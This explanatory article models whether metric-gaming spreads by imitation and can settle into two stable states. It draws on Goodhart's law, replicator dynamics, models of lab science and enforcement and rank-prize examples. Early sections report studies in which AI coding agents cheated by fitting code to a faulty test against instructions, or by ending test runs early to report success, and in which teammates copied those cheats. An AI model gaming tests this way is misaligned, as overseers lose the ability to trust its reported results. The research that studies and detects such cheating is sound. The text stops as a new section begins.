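# Can metric-gaming spread by imitation and settle into two stable states?

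## What metric-gaming, imitation and stable states are

Metric-gaming means raising a score without achieving the goal it stands for, or at that goal's expense. It occurs in schools, firms and scientific fields that work under shared metrics, and in 2026 researchers also recorded it passing from one AI agent to another. Gaming can spread because members of a group copy colleagues who do well. A stronger claim is that copying can produce two stable states under the same rules, one with little gaming and one with a lot, so that where a group starts determines where it ends up. There is good evidence that gaming spreads, but two stable states require further conditions, and researchers have tested for them far less.

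For example, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents (AI systems that write and run software with little human direction) programming problems in which one automated test was faulty, so that correct code failed it. An honest agent could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, but some agents cheated by writing code to fit the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Agents built on one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In the team version, every agent could open a shared file with the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, marked as accepted if it had passed the tests and as rejected otherwise. If an agent passed by cheating, its teammates could therefore see both that it had passed and how.

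An observer cannot tell from a pass alone whether an agent solved the task. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, therefore ran submissions through two evaluators. The lenient one used a standard testing tool that the submitted code could interfere with, for instance by ending the test run early and reporting success. The strict one ran the solution in isolation and compared its answers with the expected ones. They counted a submission as a confirmed cheat only if it contained one of three known tricks, passed the lenient evaluator and failed the strict one. Outside software, a strict evaluator is often expensive or missing, and observers have to infer gaming from indirect evidence.

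### Goodhart's law, by accident and by design

Metric-gaming falls under Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a regularity in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". As El-Mhamdi and Hoang note in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), the better-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

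*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, three of which can operate without anyone gaming the metric. In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus random error, so selecting the highest scores also selects large errors. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a range where the old relation between score and goal no longer holds, as when the wind blows harder than the instruments can measure accurately. Causal Goodhart comes from the regulator's own intervention. For example, using a wind-speed model to build a large number of windmills changes the wind that the model described.

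Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent with its own goals. The usual example is the bounty that British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid for dead cobras, which led some people to breed cobras. Metric-gaming belongs in this category. Like the cobra breeders, the coding agent that fits its program to a faulty test raises its score in a way the designer had not anticipated.

This difference between accident and exploitation matters for imitation because a colleague can reuse the method behind a cheat on the next task, but can reuse little from a lucky pass. Scores can also drift away from goals without any gaming, so a falling correlation between the two is not enough to show that anybody cheats. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied measures whose errors follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very large errors are fairly common. They estimated that selecting a group narrower than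 about the top 49% of scores may be counterproductive even if the measure correlates with the goal at 0.9. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation of the measure is useless for the goal, and strong when it does harm.

Reward hacking is metric-gaming by an AI system, such as passing an automated test without solving the task. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, list specification gaming and reward gaming as near-synonyms. Their survey takes a formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, which requires that optimising the proxy lower performance on the true objective. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, use a wider definition, which requires only that a system earn high reward by exploiting a badly specified objective without meeting the intended goal. The wider definition is more useful here because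 an agent can copy a trick whether or not it makes the work worse. Preventing every such trick is probably impossible, since *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites a proof by Skalse and colleagues that a proxy reward is unhackable only if either it or the true reward is constant.

### How imitation changes the share gaming

A model of copying needs two quantities. The share gaming, x, is the fraction of the population that games the metric. The payoff advantage, Δ(x), is a gaming agent's payoff minus an honest agent's when the share gaming is x. The payoff includes whatever others respond to when they choose whom to copy, such as a bonus, a promotion or an accepted submission, minus the expected penalty for getting caught.

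Payoff-biased imitation means copying others with a probability that rises with how much better they are doing. *The Emergence of Chaos in Population Game Dynamics Induced by Comparisons* (Bielawski, Cholewa and Falniowski, 2024) credits its best-known form to Dirk Helbing. Under Helbing's rule, each agent occasionally looks at another agent chosen at random. If the other agent earns more, the observer switches to its behaviour at a rate proportional to the difference in payoff. Otherwise, the observer keeps its current behaviour.

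An equation for x follows in a few lines. Suppose that gaming pays, so that Δ(x) is positive.

1. A share 1−x of the population is honest, and each honest agent who looks at a random other finds a gaming one with probability x.
2. Having found one, the honest agent switches at a rate Δ(x), in units of time that make the constant of proportionality equal to 1.
3. The flow from honesty to gaming is therefore (1−x) · x · Δ(x). Nobody moves the other way, since nobody copies an agent who earns less.

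If Δ(x) is negative, the same reasoning gives a flow of equal form out of gaming, and x falls. One formula covers both cases:

dx/dt = x(1−x)Δ(x)

This is the replicator equation, which biologists first used to model natural selection, with reproduction instead of copying. The factor x(1−x) is largest when half the population games. It is zero when nobody games, because there is no gamer to copy, so gaming can spread only after some agent starts it without imitating anyone. The factor is also zero when everyone games, because nobody is left to convert.

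Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, showed that the replicator equation holds for a very large population even when agents compare the results of single encounters instead of long-run averages, but that it fails if the chance of switching is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference. Rare punishment illustrates why the proportional rule matters. Suppose a gaming agent finishes 1 ahead of an honest one in 95 comparisons out of 100, but is caught in the other five and finishes 30 behind. Gaming then loses 0.55 on average. If agents copy in proportion to the payoff difference, the five large losses outweigh the 95 small gains, and gaming shrinks. If they instead copy anyone who is ahead in a single comparison, by whatever margin, gaming wins 95 times in 100 and spreads even though it loses on average.

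### Reading the line diagram

Because x is a single number, each possible state of the population is a point on a line from 0 to 1. In the diagram below, arrows show the direction in which x moves, filled circles mark stable resting points, and open circles mark unstable ones. The diagram follows the convention in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (Traulsen and Hauert, 2008).

```
Gaming wins          ○ → → → → → → → ●
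Honesty wins         ● ← ← ← ← ← ← ← ○
Stable mixture       ○ → → → ● ← ← ← ○
Two stable states    ● ← ← ← ○ → → → ●
                     x=0           x=1
```

Since x(1−x) is positive between 0 and 1, the direction of the arrows there depends only on the sign of Δ(x). They point right where gaming does better and left where honesty does better. The population can rest at 0, at 1, and at any x where the two behaviours do equally well. A resting point is stable if the arrows lead the population back to it after a small push away.

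In the simplest case, one behaviour has the higher payoff whatever the other agents do. If Δ(x) is positive throughout, gaming spreads from any initial group, however small, to the whole population. If Δ(x) is negative throughout, gaming dies out. Either way there is one stable state, and the starting point affects only how long the population takes to reach it.

A stable mixture arises when gaming has an advantage while it is rare and loses it once it is common. If Δ(x) = 2 − 5x, gaming has the advantage below x = 0.4, so x rises, and honesty has the advantage above 0.4, so x falls. The population settles with 40% gaming. This assumes that agents revise their behaviour in small steps. If the whole population revises in large, simultaneous rounds, it can overshoot, and Bielawski and colleagues proved that some imitation rules then produce chaotic swings that never settle.

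Reversing the sign gives Δ(x) = 5x − 2, which produces two stable states. The resting point is still 0.4, but gaming now does worse than honesty below that share and better above it. Under the same rules, a population that starts at 39% gaming falls to zero, and one that starts at 41% rises to 100%. The value 0.4 is the tipping point, the unstable share that separates starting points that lead to one stable state from those that lead to the other. Traulsen and Hauert give the general condition for payoffs earned in random pairwise encounters. For gaming, the condition is that a gaming agent does better than an honest one against gaming partners and worse against honest partners.

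Two stable states can both be mixtures rather than extremes. If Δ(x) starts above zero and crosses it downward, then upward, then downward again, the population has a low stable mixture and a high one, with a tipping point in between. Under payoff-biased imitation, a tipping point requires Δ(x) to rise through zero somewhere as gaming becomes more common. Conformist copying, in which agents copy the common behaviour more than in proportion to its frequency, can also create one. The equation leaves out chance, which also moves x in a finite population. Traulsen and Hauert show that a mixture that is permanent under the equation eventually drifts to one extreme, although the average wait grows exponentially with population size.

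### What two stable states would look like in data

Three of the four lines in the diagram allow gaming to spread, so spread alone is not evidence of two stable states. Even the shape of the growth can mislead. With a constant advantage Δ = 1, gaming that starts at 1% needs about 2.4 units of time to reach 10%, then only 2.2 more to reach 50%. An observer would see a long quiet period followed by a surge, and might well report that the population had tipped, although this population has no tipping point and would have ended at full gaming from any start above zero. Growth from a very small share is, if anything, a sign against a stable honest state, because when that state is stable a few cheats should die out. (In a team of four, of course, one cheat is already a quarter of the population.)

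Better signs exist, and each has its rivals:

- Dependence on the starting point. Groups with the same rules, tasks and kinds of member end at different levels because some began above the tipping point and others below it. The observer has to wait until x stops moving, since slow convergence to a single state looks the same for a while.
- A threshold. Small introductions of gaming fade and larger ones take off. A threshold can also appear when a condition such as the rate of audits changes gradually: little happens, and then x jumps. A single stable state that responds steeply to audits would produce a similar picture.
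- Similar groups at different levels. This is the easiest sign to find and the weakest, because the groups may differ in some incentive that nobody recorded.
- Hysteresis, which means that the outcome persists after the condition that caused it has been reversed.

Hysteresis is easiest to see by varying the penalties and effort that gaming involves. Let the advantage of gaming be Δ(x) = 5x − c, where c stands for those penalties and effort; the earlier example had c = 2. If enforcement lapses so far that c falls below zero, gaming is advantageous even for a lone agent, and it spreads from a few agents to the whole population. Restoring c to 2 doesn't reverse the spread, because the population is now at x = 1, above the tipping point of 0.4. Full gaming becomes unstable only when c exceeds 5. When c is between 0 and 5, no gaming and full gaming are both stable, and which one the group is in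 depends on its history.

Ecologists have struggled with this kind of evidence for longer than researchers who study metrics have, and their standards apply here too. Beisner et al. (2003) distinguish two ways of moving a community between states, changing the variable itself (here x) and changing the underlying conditions (here c), and conclude that demonstrating alternative stable states requires the same type of experimental evidence for both. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003) say that field observations can hint at such states. Schröder, Persson and De Roos (2005), in *Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states*, require stricter proof. They found that most earlier studies had used indirect methods whose results remain open to other explanations. They accept four kinds of experiment as conclusive: a discontinuous response to a changing condition, a failure to recover after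 a disturbance, divergence from different starting conditions, and random divergence.

A positive result from such an experiment holds only for a range of conditions and may not hold at a nearby site. *Experimental support for alternative attractors on coral reefs* reports field experiments in Moorea, French Polynesia, that showed hysteresis in the relation between grazing by herbivores and the growth of seaweed. Under prevailing conditions, seaweed was an alternative stable state in the lagoon but not on the fore reef, because grazing there fell outside the range in which the hysteresis occurred.

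## Why copying success often leads to one outcome

When agents copy success, a population can have two stable states only if the payoff advantage of gaming over honesty, Δ(x), changes from negative to positive as the share of gamers, x, rises. Otherwise it has one stable state, however eagerly its members copy. In the replicator equation, dx/dt = x(1−x)Δ(x), the sign of Δ(x) determines whether gaming spreads or declines. Each new gamer gives the others one more example to follow, but the number of examples affects only the speed of change.

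### When the advantage is constant

Suppose that gaming always earns 0.5 more than honesty, whatever the other agents do. The equation is easiest to solve for the odds of gaming, y = x/(1−x), which is the number of gaming agents per honest one. Differentiating gives dy/dt = (dx/dt)/(1−x)², and substituting the replicator equation turns this into dy/dt = Δy. The odds therefore grow exponentially:

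x/(1−x) = [x₀/(1−x₀)] · e^(Δt)

where x₀ is the starting share. Going from 1% to 99% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The time this takes is ln(9,801)/Δ, or 9.19/0.5, which is about 18.4 units. If the unit is a year, gaming needs 4.8 years to reach 10%, another 8.8 to reach 90%, and 4.8 more to reach 99%. Starting ten times lower, at 0.1%, delays everything by 4.6 years and changes nothing else.

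Dividing the equation by x gives the rate at which each existing gamer gains followers, (1−x)Δ. This rate is highest at the start, when almost everyone can still be converted, so gaming is not at a disadvantage when it is rare.

### When gaming dilutes its own reward

The advantage of gaming often shrinks as it spreads, because gamers compete with each other for the same reward. For example, a firm might set aside $300 per employee and split the pool equally among those who reach a sales target. One in five honest employees reaches the target, while employees who game it always do, at a cost of $400 each in effort and risk.

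If a share x of the staff is gaming, a fraction 0.2 + 0.8x reaches the target, and each of them receives 300/(0.2 + 0.8x) dollars. Gaming raises an employee's chance of a bonus by 0.8, so its advantage is

Δ(x) = 240/(0.2 + 0.8x) − 400

The first employee to game collects a bonus of about $1,500 and ends up $800 better off than an honest colleague. If everyone games, the bonus is only $300, and a gaming employee ends up $160 worse off than an honest one would. The two behaviours earn the same when half the employees game (x = 0.5). The bonus is then $500, so a gaming employee keeps $100 after costs, and an honest employee, who has a one-in-five chance of the bonus, also earns $100 on average. Copying brings the firm to 50% gaming from any mixed starting point.

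Changing the size of the pool moves this state but doesn't create a second one. For a pool of p dollars per head, the stable share is p/400 − 0.25 when p is between 100 and 500. Below $100 per head, gaming dies out, and above $500 everyone ends up gaming. If a firm cut its pool from $400 to $200 per head, gaming would fall from 75% to 25%. Restoring the pool would bring it back to 75%, so there is no hysteresis.

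### Gaming as an infection

Observers often cannot measure payoffs. They can still describe gaming as an infection that passes from person to person:

dx/dt = βx(1−x) − μx

Here β is the rate at which a gaming agent converts the honest agents it meets, and μ is the rate at which gaming agents stop gaming for any reason. Each exposure has the same chance of converting an honest agent, so this is a simple contagion. A model in which agents need several exposures before they convert behaves differently and belongs with conformist copying.

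Factoring the right-hand side gives x(β − μ − βx), so the population can rest at x = 0 or at x = 1 − μ/β. The second value is positive only if β is larger than μ. There are two cases:

- If β is at most μ, gaming agents give up at least as fast as they recruit. Gaming dies out from any starting share, and zero is the only stable state.
- If β exceeds μ, zero becomes unstable, and even a tiny outbreak grows until the share reaches 1 − μ/β, now the only stable state.

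With β = 0.6 and μ = 0.2 per month, for example, an agent games for five months on average. In a mostly honest population, it recruits three others in that time, and the share of agents gaming settles at two-thirds. If the organisation raises μ to 0.7, each gaming agent recruits fewer than one other on average, and the practice disappears.

The infection model does have a threshold, but it is in the ratio of β to μ, not in x. With μ at 0.2, gaming dies out when β is 0.19, settles at 9% when β is 0.22, and settles at 50% when β is 0.4. If β drifted upwards over a few years, gaming would appear where there had been none and climb steeply. This could be mistaken for a tipping point, but lowering β again would bring the share back down along the same path.

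The infection equation is the replicator equation with Δ(x) = β − μ/(1−x), an advantage that falls as x rises. Like the shared bonus pool, it has one stable state because each new gamer makes the next one harder to recruit.

Some agents also start gaming without copying anyone, as some of Vaid's coding agents did when they worked alone. If this happens at a rate ε, the equation gains a term ε(1−x). The right-hand side is then positive at x = 0 and negative at x = 1, and because it is quadratic in x, it crosses zero only once in between. The population therefore still has one stable state whatever the three rates are, but x is now always above zero in that state.

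### Laboratories that copy productive laboratories

The best-known model of copying under a flawed metric concerns science. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) simulates 100 laboratories that compete on the number of papers they publish. Careless methods raise the publication count at the expense of true findings. Their spread is metric-gaming without intent, because nobody in the model cheats or thinks about strategy.

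Two variables describe a laboratory's methods. Power, W, is the probability that it detects an effect that really exists. Effort, e, runs from 1 to 100 and stands for everything a laboratory does to avoid false positives. The probability of declaring a false hypothesis true is

α = W / (1 + (1−W)e)

Effort lowers this rate but takes time, so a laboratory with effort e begins a new study in each time step with probability 1 − 0.2·log₁₀(e). One new hypothesis in ten is true, and journals publish new findings only when they are positive.

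The simulations start with power W = 0.8 and effort e = 75, which gives a false-positive rate of 5%. Under these formulas, a careful laboratory with those starting values begins a study in 63% of time steps and gets a positive result from one study in eight, so it publishes about 0.08 papers per step. A laboratory with the same power but minimum effort has a false-positive rate of 67%. It starts a study in every step and publishes 0.68 papers per step, almost nine times as many. About 88% of its new findings are false, compared with 36% for the careful laboratory.

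At the end of each step, the program draws ten laboratories at random, and the one with the highest accumulated payoff founds a new laboratory that inherits its methods, with occasional small random changes. To keep the number of laboratories constant, the oldest in another random ten closes. Smaldino and McElreath use this copying to represent both successful scientists training students who set up their own laboratories and outsiders adopting the methods of prestigious groups.

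When power stayed at 0.8 and effort could evolve, average effort fell to its minimum and false discoveries came to dominate the literature. When effort stayed constant and power could evolve, power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, and laboratories ended up declaring every hypothesis true.

Without replication, a laboratory's output depends only on its own methods, so low effort gives the same advantage whether one laboratory in 100 is careless or 99 are, as in the constant-Δ case. Every small reduction in effort also increases output, so no barrier separates careful from careless science, and a field that started with intermediate effort would end in the same place.

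Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop the decline in effort with replication. If a finding failed to replicate, the original laboratory received a penalty 100 times the finding's value. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to its minimum, though more slowly. They attribute this to careless laboratories that escape detection and so perform best. Choosing the best of ten laboratories favours these lucky ones, much as copying whoever is ahead in a single comparison lets gaming spread despite rare, heavy punishment.

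In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) reproduced the main result with a new program, which Kohrt wrote from the published description without consulting the original code. Effort again collapsed, and the false-positive rate again rose to 0.67.

The check also exposed a coding error in the runs where laboratories could evolve their own rate of replication. In the corrected version, that rate climbs to nearly 100% after about 730,000 time steps, because careless replications take little effort and are easy to publish. It falls again once careless new findings bring even higher payoffs. The end point is unchanged and does not seem to depend on the best-of-ten rule. Kohrt and colleagues note that *Open science and modified funding lotteries* (2019), a follow-up by Smaldino and two other colleagues, also tried a rule under which laboratories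 reproduce in proportion to their payoffs, with qualitatively the same results.

### A motive that stops the decline part-way

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, laboratories benefit from a true finding only through its effect on their careers. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* (Braganza, 2022) models agents, typically 100, who compete on a proxy, such as publications, patient numbers or test scores, but who also care to some degree about the goal behind it.

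Each agent has a practice, which Braganza represents as an angle θ, and a level of effort e. At θ = 0 the agent works purely for the proxy. A second angle, γ, separates the proxy from the goal, so γ = 0 for a perfect proxy. The agent's proxy score is e·cos θ, and its contribution to the goal is e·cos(γ−θ). In the main runs γ is 45°, so an agent working purely for the proxy contributes 71% as much to the goal as one working equally hard purely for the goal.

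Every time step has two phases. In the first, agents adjust their effort to maximise the sum of three terms:

- satisfaction from the goal, equal to their contribution multiplied by a constant g, the strength of the intrinsic motive;
- the gain or loss from standing above or below a survival threshold in the proxy ranking, with losses weighing 2.25 times as much as equal gains;
- minus the cost of effort, e²/t, where t is the agent's talent.

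In the second phase, some agents below the threshold lose their places. Each newcomer copies the practice of a randomly chosen agent above the threshold, with a random deviation of about two degrees. The intensity of competition sets the threshold. At an intensity of 0.9, only the top 10% are safe.

With g = 0, average practice moved towards the proxy, and faster under harsher competition, in line with Smaldino and McElreath. With g = 1 and 10,000 time steps, the population stopped short of full proxy orientation and settled at one average level of corruption, Braganza's term for orientation towards the proxy at the goal's expense. The intensity of competition changed how long the population took to reach that level but had little effect on the level itself, which depended mainly on the quality of the proxy and the strength of the intrinsic motive. When agents could also choose their practice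 deliberately, the equilibrium angle was about twice as far from pure proxy work.

A simplified version of the model shows why there is one such level. Let each unit of proxy score bring a constant reward s, in place of the threshold. The agent then chooses

e = (t/2) · [g·cos(γ−θ) + s·cos θ]

Turning towards the proxy has two effects on the score, e·cos θ. Each unit of effort yields more score, since cos θ rises, but the agent finds the work less worthwhile and puts in less effort, since cos(γ−θ) falls. The score is highest where the two effects balance:

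tan 2θ = g·sin γ / (s + g·cos γ)

If g and s are equal and γ is 45°, the best-scoring practice is at 11.25°. If g is zero, it is at 0°, which is full corruption. The score has a single peak between pure proxy work and pure goal work, so agents who copy high scorers in small steps approach it from either side. Braganza explains the full model the same way, saying that agents who drift past the equilibrium are too poorly motivated to keep up. The drift also halted in a variant with a linear reward and copying in proportion to score.

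An earlier version, *Proxyeconomics, the inevitable corruption of proxy-based competition* (2019), makes the broad claim that any such system is likely to converge on an equilibrium level of corruption. The simulations support this for the mechanism they contain. Most runs began with practices spread evenly between proxy and goal. In another set, every agent began fully goal-oriented, and practices still moved to the equilibrium as long as newcomers deviated from the agents they copied. Neither starting point puts the whole population at θ = 0, where a second, fully corrupted stable state would be most likely to appear. The single peak in the simplified version suggests that no such state exists, but a direct test would need to start every agent at θ = 0.

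Braganza calls the outcome "lock-in" because it persists even though agents value the goal and know how little they contribute to it. Populations with different histories reach the same level, so they are not trapped by their history, as the term suggests. A better proxy or a stronger motive would change that level.

Braganza also thinks the evidence fits a decline that stops part-way better than one that continues unchecked. In their own paper, Smaldino and McElreath review 44 surveys of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences. Average power to detect small effects was only 0.24, with no trend between 1960 and 2011. Consistently low power is compatible with Braganza's equilibrium, but a field stuck in the worse of two stable states would show the same pattern.

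The argument for a single level depends most on the assumption that g stays constant. If agents cared less about the goal when their colleagues ignored it, the intrinsic motive would weaken as gaming spread, and the argument would no longer hold. The earlier version mentions a motive shaped by neighbouring agents as a possible extension of the model.

### When effort also improves the hypotheses

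Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, which appeared in a journal in 2021, replied to Smaldino and McElreath and did find two stable outcomes. Their main change concerns where hypotheses come from. In the original model a laboratory draws them blindly, and 10% are true whatever it does. Stewart and Plotkin let effort improve the draw, because a laboratory that reads the literature and develops theory can discard unlikely ideas before testing them. The probability that a hypothesis is true becomes

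P(T) = [b₀ + b₁(e−1)] / e

which rises from b₀ at minimum effort towards b₁ at very high effort. Effort still slows research down and still makes positive results rarer for any given hypothesis.

In simulations of 100 laboratories without replication, science deteriorated as before when only 1% of hypotheses were true regardless of effort, and it also deteriorated when 25% were. When laboratories could raise the share from 1% towards 25% by working harder, effort rose and false positives fell close to the technical minimum. Science was therefore worse when good hypotheses were common regardless of effort than when laboratories had to work for them, because only in the second case does a laboratory lose good hypotheses by cutting corners.

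Their mathematical analysis shows that the system is then "bi-stable". The outcome with minimum effort never disappears, but for many parameter values there is also a second stable outcome with high effort. The publication rate shows why. The table below applies their formulas with b₀ = 1%, b₁ = 25%, a lowest attainable false-positive rate of 4%, and the remaining parameters from Smaldino and McElreath.

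| Effort e | Hypotheses that are true | False-positive rate | Positive findings that are false | Papers per time step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 99% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 13% | 8% | 34% | 0.19 |
| 7 | 22% | 5% | 14% | 0.21 |
| 20 | 24% | 4% | 12% | 0.20 |

A laboratory at e = 7 is at a small local peak, where working slightly more or slightly less would reduce the number of papers it publishes. The highest peak is at minimum effort, where a laboratory declares everything true and publishes almost five times as much.

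Good science is therefore stable in this model only because laboratories change their methods in small steps. Stewart and Plotkin say that they test each state against strategies that differ slightly from the norm. Without replication, a laboratory's output still depends on its own effort alone, so Δ between the practices in the first and third rows is 0.79 papers per step at every share of careless laboratories. If one laboratory dropped straight to minimum effort and others could copy its methods in full, carelessness would spread from it through the field.

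Whether the good state would last depends on what agents can copy. Students pick up the many habits that make up research methods gradually, so it is reasonable to assume small steps there. But a coding agent that can open a teammate's accepted file can copy a complete cheat in one round, and this kind of barrier would not protect against that.

With the same values of b₀ and b₁ and no replication, the good state also requires that careful work can cut the false-positive rate to 8% or less. Better theory or a small amount of replication raises that limit. As Smaldino and McElreath had found, replication without theory did not rescue good science. When laboratories could choose how much to replicate and failed replications carried a heavy penalty, replication died out. Replication maintained by policy could greatly widen the range of starting points that led to good science.

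Unlike the other models in this section, models with replication make a laboratory's payoff depend on how careful its rivals are. In Stewart and Plotkin's equations, a laboratory that publishes a false finding receives a large penalty only if the laboratory repeating the study detects the error. Among laboratories at e = 7, about 95% of attempts to replicate a false finding fail, and the original laboratory is penalized. If every laboratory declares every hypothesis true, no replication fails and no one is penalized. Careless work therefore becomes safer as more laboratories do it, so its advantage rises with x.

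## How gaming can pay more as more agents do it

An advantage that rises with the share gaming, like that of careless work in Stewart and Plotkin's model, can make both extremes stable. For a population to stay honest when nobody games and to keep gaming when everybody does, the condition is

Δ(0) < 0 < Δ(1)

This follows from the replicator equation. When x is close to zero, the equation is approximately dx/dt = Δ(0)·x, so a small group of gamers shrinks exponentially if Δ(0) is negative. When x is close to 1, a small group of honest agents shrinks in the same way if Δ(1) is positive. For both states to be stable, a lone gamer must do worse than the honest agents around it, and a lone honest agent must do worse than the gamers around it. If Δ(x) has no jumps, it then crosses zero somewhere between x = 0 and x = 1, which creates a tipping point.

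A rising advantage does not by itself produce two stable states. If Δ(x) = 0.2 + 0.6x, the advantage of gaming is four times as large when everyone games as when no one does, but it is positive even for the first gamer, so everyone ends up gaming. If Δ(x) = 0.6x − 0.8, the disadvantage of gaming shrinks as more agents do it but never disappears, so gaming dies out.

One or both stable states can also be a mixture of agents who game and agents who don't. Overstretched enforcement, prizes awarded by rank, and an evaluator who adjusts to gaming can each make Δ(x) rise from negative to positive as x increases. The examples of these below use illustrative numbers, not estimates.

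### Overstretched enforcement

Suppose that gaming is worth 1 to an employee, that the penalty for it is 4, and that a firm can investigate 5% of its staff in each period. The investigators know whom to suspect and spend all their time on gamers. If no more than 5% of the staff game, they catch every gamer. Beyond that, they catch each one with probability 0.05/x. The advantage of gaming is therefore

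Δ(x) = 1 − 4·min(1, 0.05/x)

where "min" means the smaller of the two values.

| Share gaming | Chance of catching each gamer | Advantage of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | −3 |
| 10% | 50% | −1 |
| 20% | 25% | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 5% | 0.8 |

No gaming and full gaming are both stable, with a tipping point at x = 0.2. The tipping point is the firm's capacity times the penalty, divided by the gain, which here is 0.05 × 4/1. Doubling either the capacity or the penalty would move it to 0.4.

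The number of cases is a poor guide to which state the firm is in. Once more than 5% of the staff are gaming, the investigators punish 5% of the staff each period, whether 6% or all of them are gaming. In the honest state, they punish nobody. Mark Kleiman and Beau Kilmer similarly argue, in an abstract that appears in Computational Legal Studies' *The Dynamics of Deterrence* (2009), that a higher chance of punishment for each violation can reduce the total amount of punishment if it tips the population into the state with few violations.

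The tipping point depends on investigators targeting suspected gamers. If they audited 5% of all staff at random, each gamer would face a 5% chance of detection whatever the others did, so an extra gamer would not make the others any safer. Δ would be 0.8 at every x, and gaming would spread from any starting level. If they audited 30% at random, Δ would be −0.2 at every x, and gaming would die out. The outcome changes when the audit rate passes 25%, but there is no tipping point because any given rate has only one stable state.

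Most investigators are less accurate than those in the first example but more accurate than random auditors. Suppose they suspect every gamer and one honest employee in ten, and choose at random which suspects to investigate. A lone gamer then has a 50% chance of being caught, so gaming is still unprofitable, but the tipping point drops from 0.2 to 0.11. If they suspect one honest employee in five, that chance falls to 25%, and a lone gamer breaks even. With any more false suspicion, the honest state is no longer stable.

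*When Brute Force Fails* (Kleiman, 2005), a report to the US Department of Justice, applies the same reasoning to crime. When offences increase, authorities have to spread a limited capacity for punishment over more of them, so the risk per offence falls and people offend more. The same conditions can therefore sustain either a high or a low crime rate. Kleiman assumes that authorities spread their effort evenly over offences, which he calls "equal-opportunity" enforcement. This differs from auditing people at random, because the effort goes only to offenders, and a large enough number of them can overwhelm it.

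The total capacity also has to stay fixed. Kleiman contrasts this case with one in which the punishment per crime is fixed and the total varies. A firm that hired another investigator for every new batch of suspects would likewise keep each gamer's risk constant, and the feedback would disappear. *Preventing Crime Waves* (2010) shows that multiple equilibria, including a crime wave, can arise when authorities choose enforcement resources in advance and cannot readily expand them later. It also finds that setting less than the maximum penalty for moderate offences always has a net benefit in a crime wave, but often does net harm outside one.

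*Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a post by Kleiman on the blog The Volokh Conspiracy, illustrates the mechanism with two people, Al and Bob. Complying with a rule costs each of them $10, the penalty for violating it is $15, and the authorities can punish only one violation per round. If Bob complies, violating costs Al $15, $5 more than complying. If Bob violates, Al has an even chance of escaping punishment, so violating costs him $7.50 on average, $2.50 less than complying. Each therefore prefers to do whatever the other does.

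Al and Bob both comply if each expects the other to, but Kleiman lets Al move first. Al can predict that Bob will follow him in violating, since Bob would rather pay $7.50 than $10, so both violate. Each is $2.50 better off on average than if both had complied, so any harm from the violations must fall on other people. Gamers in cases like this have no reason to want to return to honesty.

### Prizes that go by rank

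Many metrics are used to rank people, and only those at the top receive a grant, a promotion or a place. Suppose that a fraction q of the population wins a prize worth 1, and every gaming agent outranks every honest one. The difference between a gamer's and an honest agent's chances of winning depends on whether there are enough prizes for all the gamers.

- If x is less than q, every gaming agent wins. The remaining q − x prizes go to the 1 − x honest agents, each of whom wins with probability (q − x)/(1 − x). The gap in winning chances is 1 − (q − x)/(1 − x), which simplifies to (1 − q)/(1 − x).
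- If x is greater than q, the gaming agents take all the prizes and each wins with probability q/x. Honest agents win nothing, so the gap is q/x.

The gap grows until x reaches q, where gamers are certain to win a prize and honest agents are certain not to. Until then, each new gamer takes a place from the honest agents, whose chances fall while gaming still guarantees a prize. Once x exceeds q, gamers take places from each other, as they do when they share a bonus pool.

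If 40% of agents win and gaming costs 0.7 of the prize, a lone gamer raises its chance of winning from 40% to 100%. The gain of 0.6 does not cover the cost, so the honest state is stable. When 14% of agents are gaming, an honest agent's chance has fallen to 30%, so gaming breaks even. Above this tipping point, gaming spreads until 57% of agents are doing it, when a gaming agent wins 70% of the time and again breaks even. The two stable states are therefore no gaming and 57% gaming.

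The same calculation with other numbers of prizes shows how much depends on their scarcity.

| Share of agents who win | Gain to a lone gamer | Tipping point | Stable share gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | none | 14% |
| 20% | 0.8 | none | 29% |
| 40% | 0.6 | 14% | 0% or 57% |
| 80% | 0.2 | 71% | 0% or 100% |

When only 10% win, an honest agent will probably lose, so the first agent to game the metric turns a likely loss into a certain win. The gain, 1 − q, exceeds the cost of 0.7 whenever q is below 0.3, so gaming can spread from zero when prizes are scarce. With fewer prizes, fewer agents can gain from gaming, which is why the stable share of gamers in the top row is only 14%. When 80% win, gaming adds little until most agents do it, at which point honest agents almost always lose.

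A temporary shortage of prizes can therefore have a lasting effect. Suppose an honest population with prizes for 40% of its agents loses half of those prizes for a few years. Gaming appears and rises towards 29%. If the organisation then restores the prizes, gaming is already above the tipping point of 14% and increases to 57%.

Two stable states do not require gaming to always beat honest work, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the trick works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the gamer ranked among the honest agents. With prizes for 40% of agents, the stable states are still 0 and 0.57, but the tipping point rises from 0.14 to 0.39. If the trick works less than 70% of the time, gaming can never recover its cost of 0.7, and it dies out however many agents start out gaming.

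### An evaluator who adjusts to gaming

The third mechanism requires an evaluator who knows roughly how many agents are gaming, but not which ones, and who discounts the score accordingly. It works even without penalties or a limited number of prizes.

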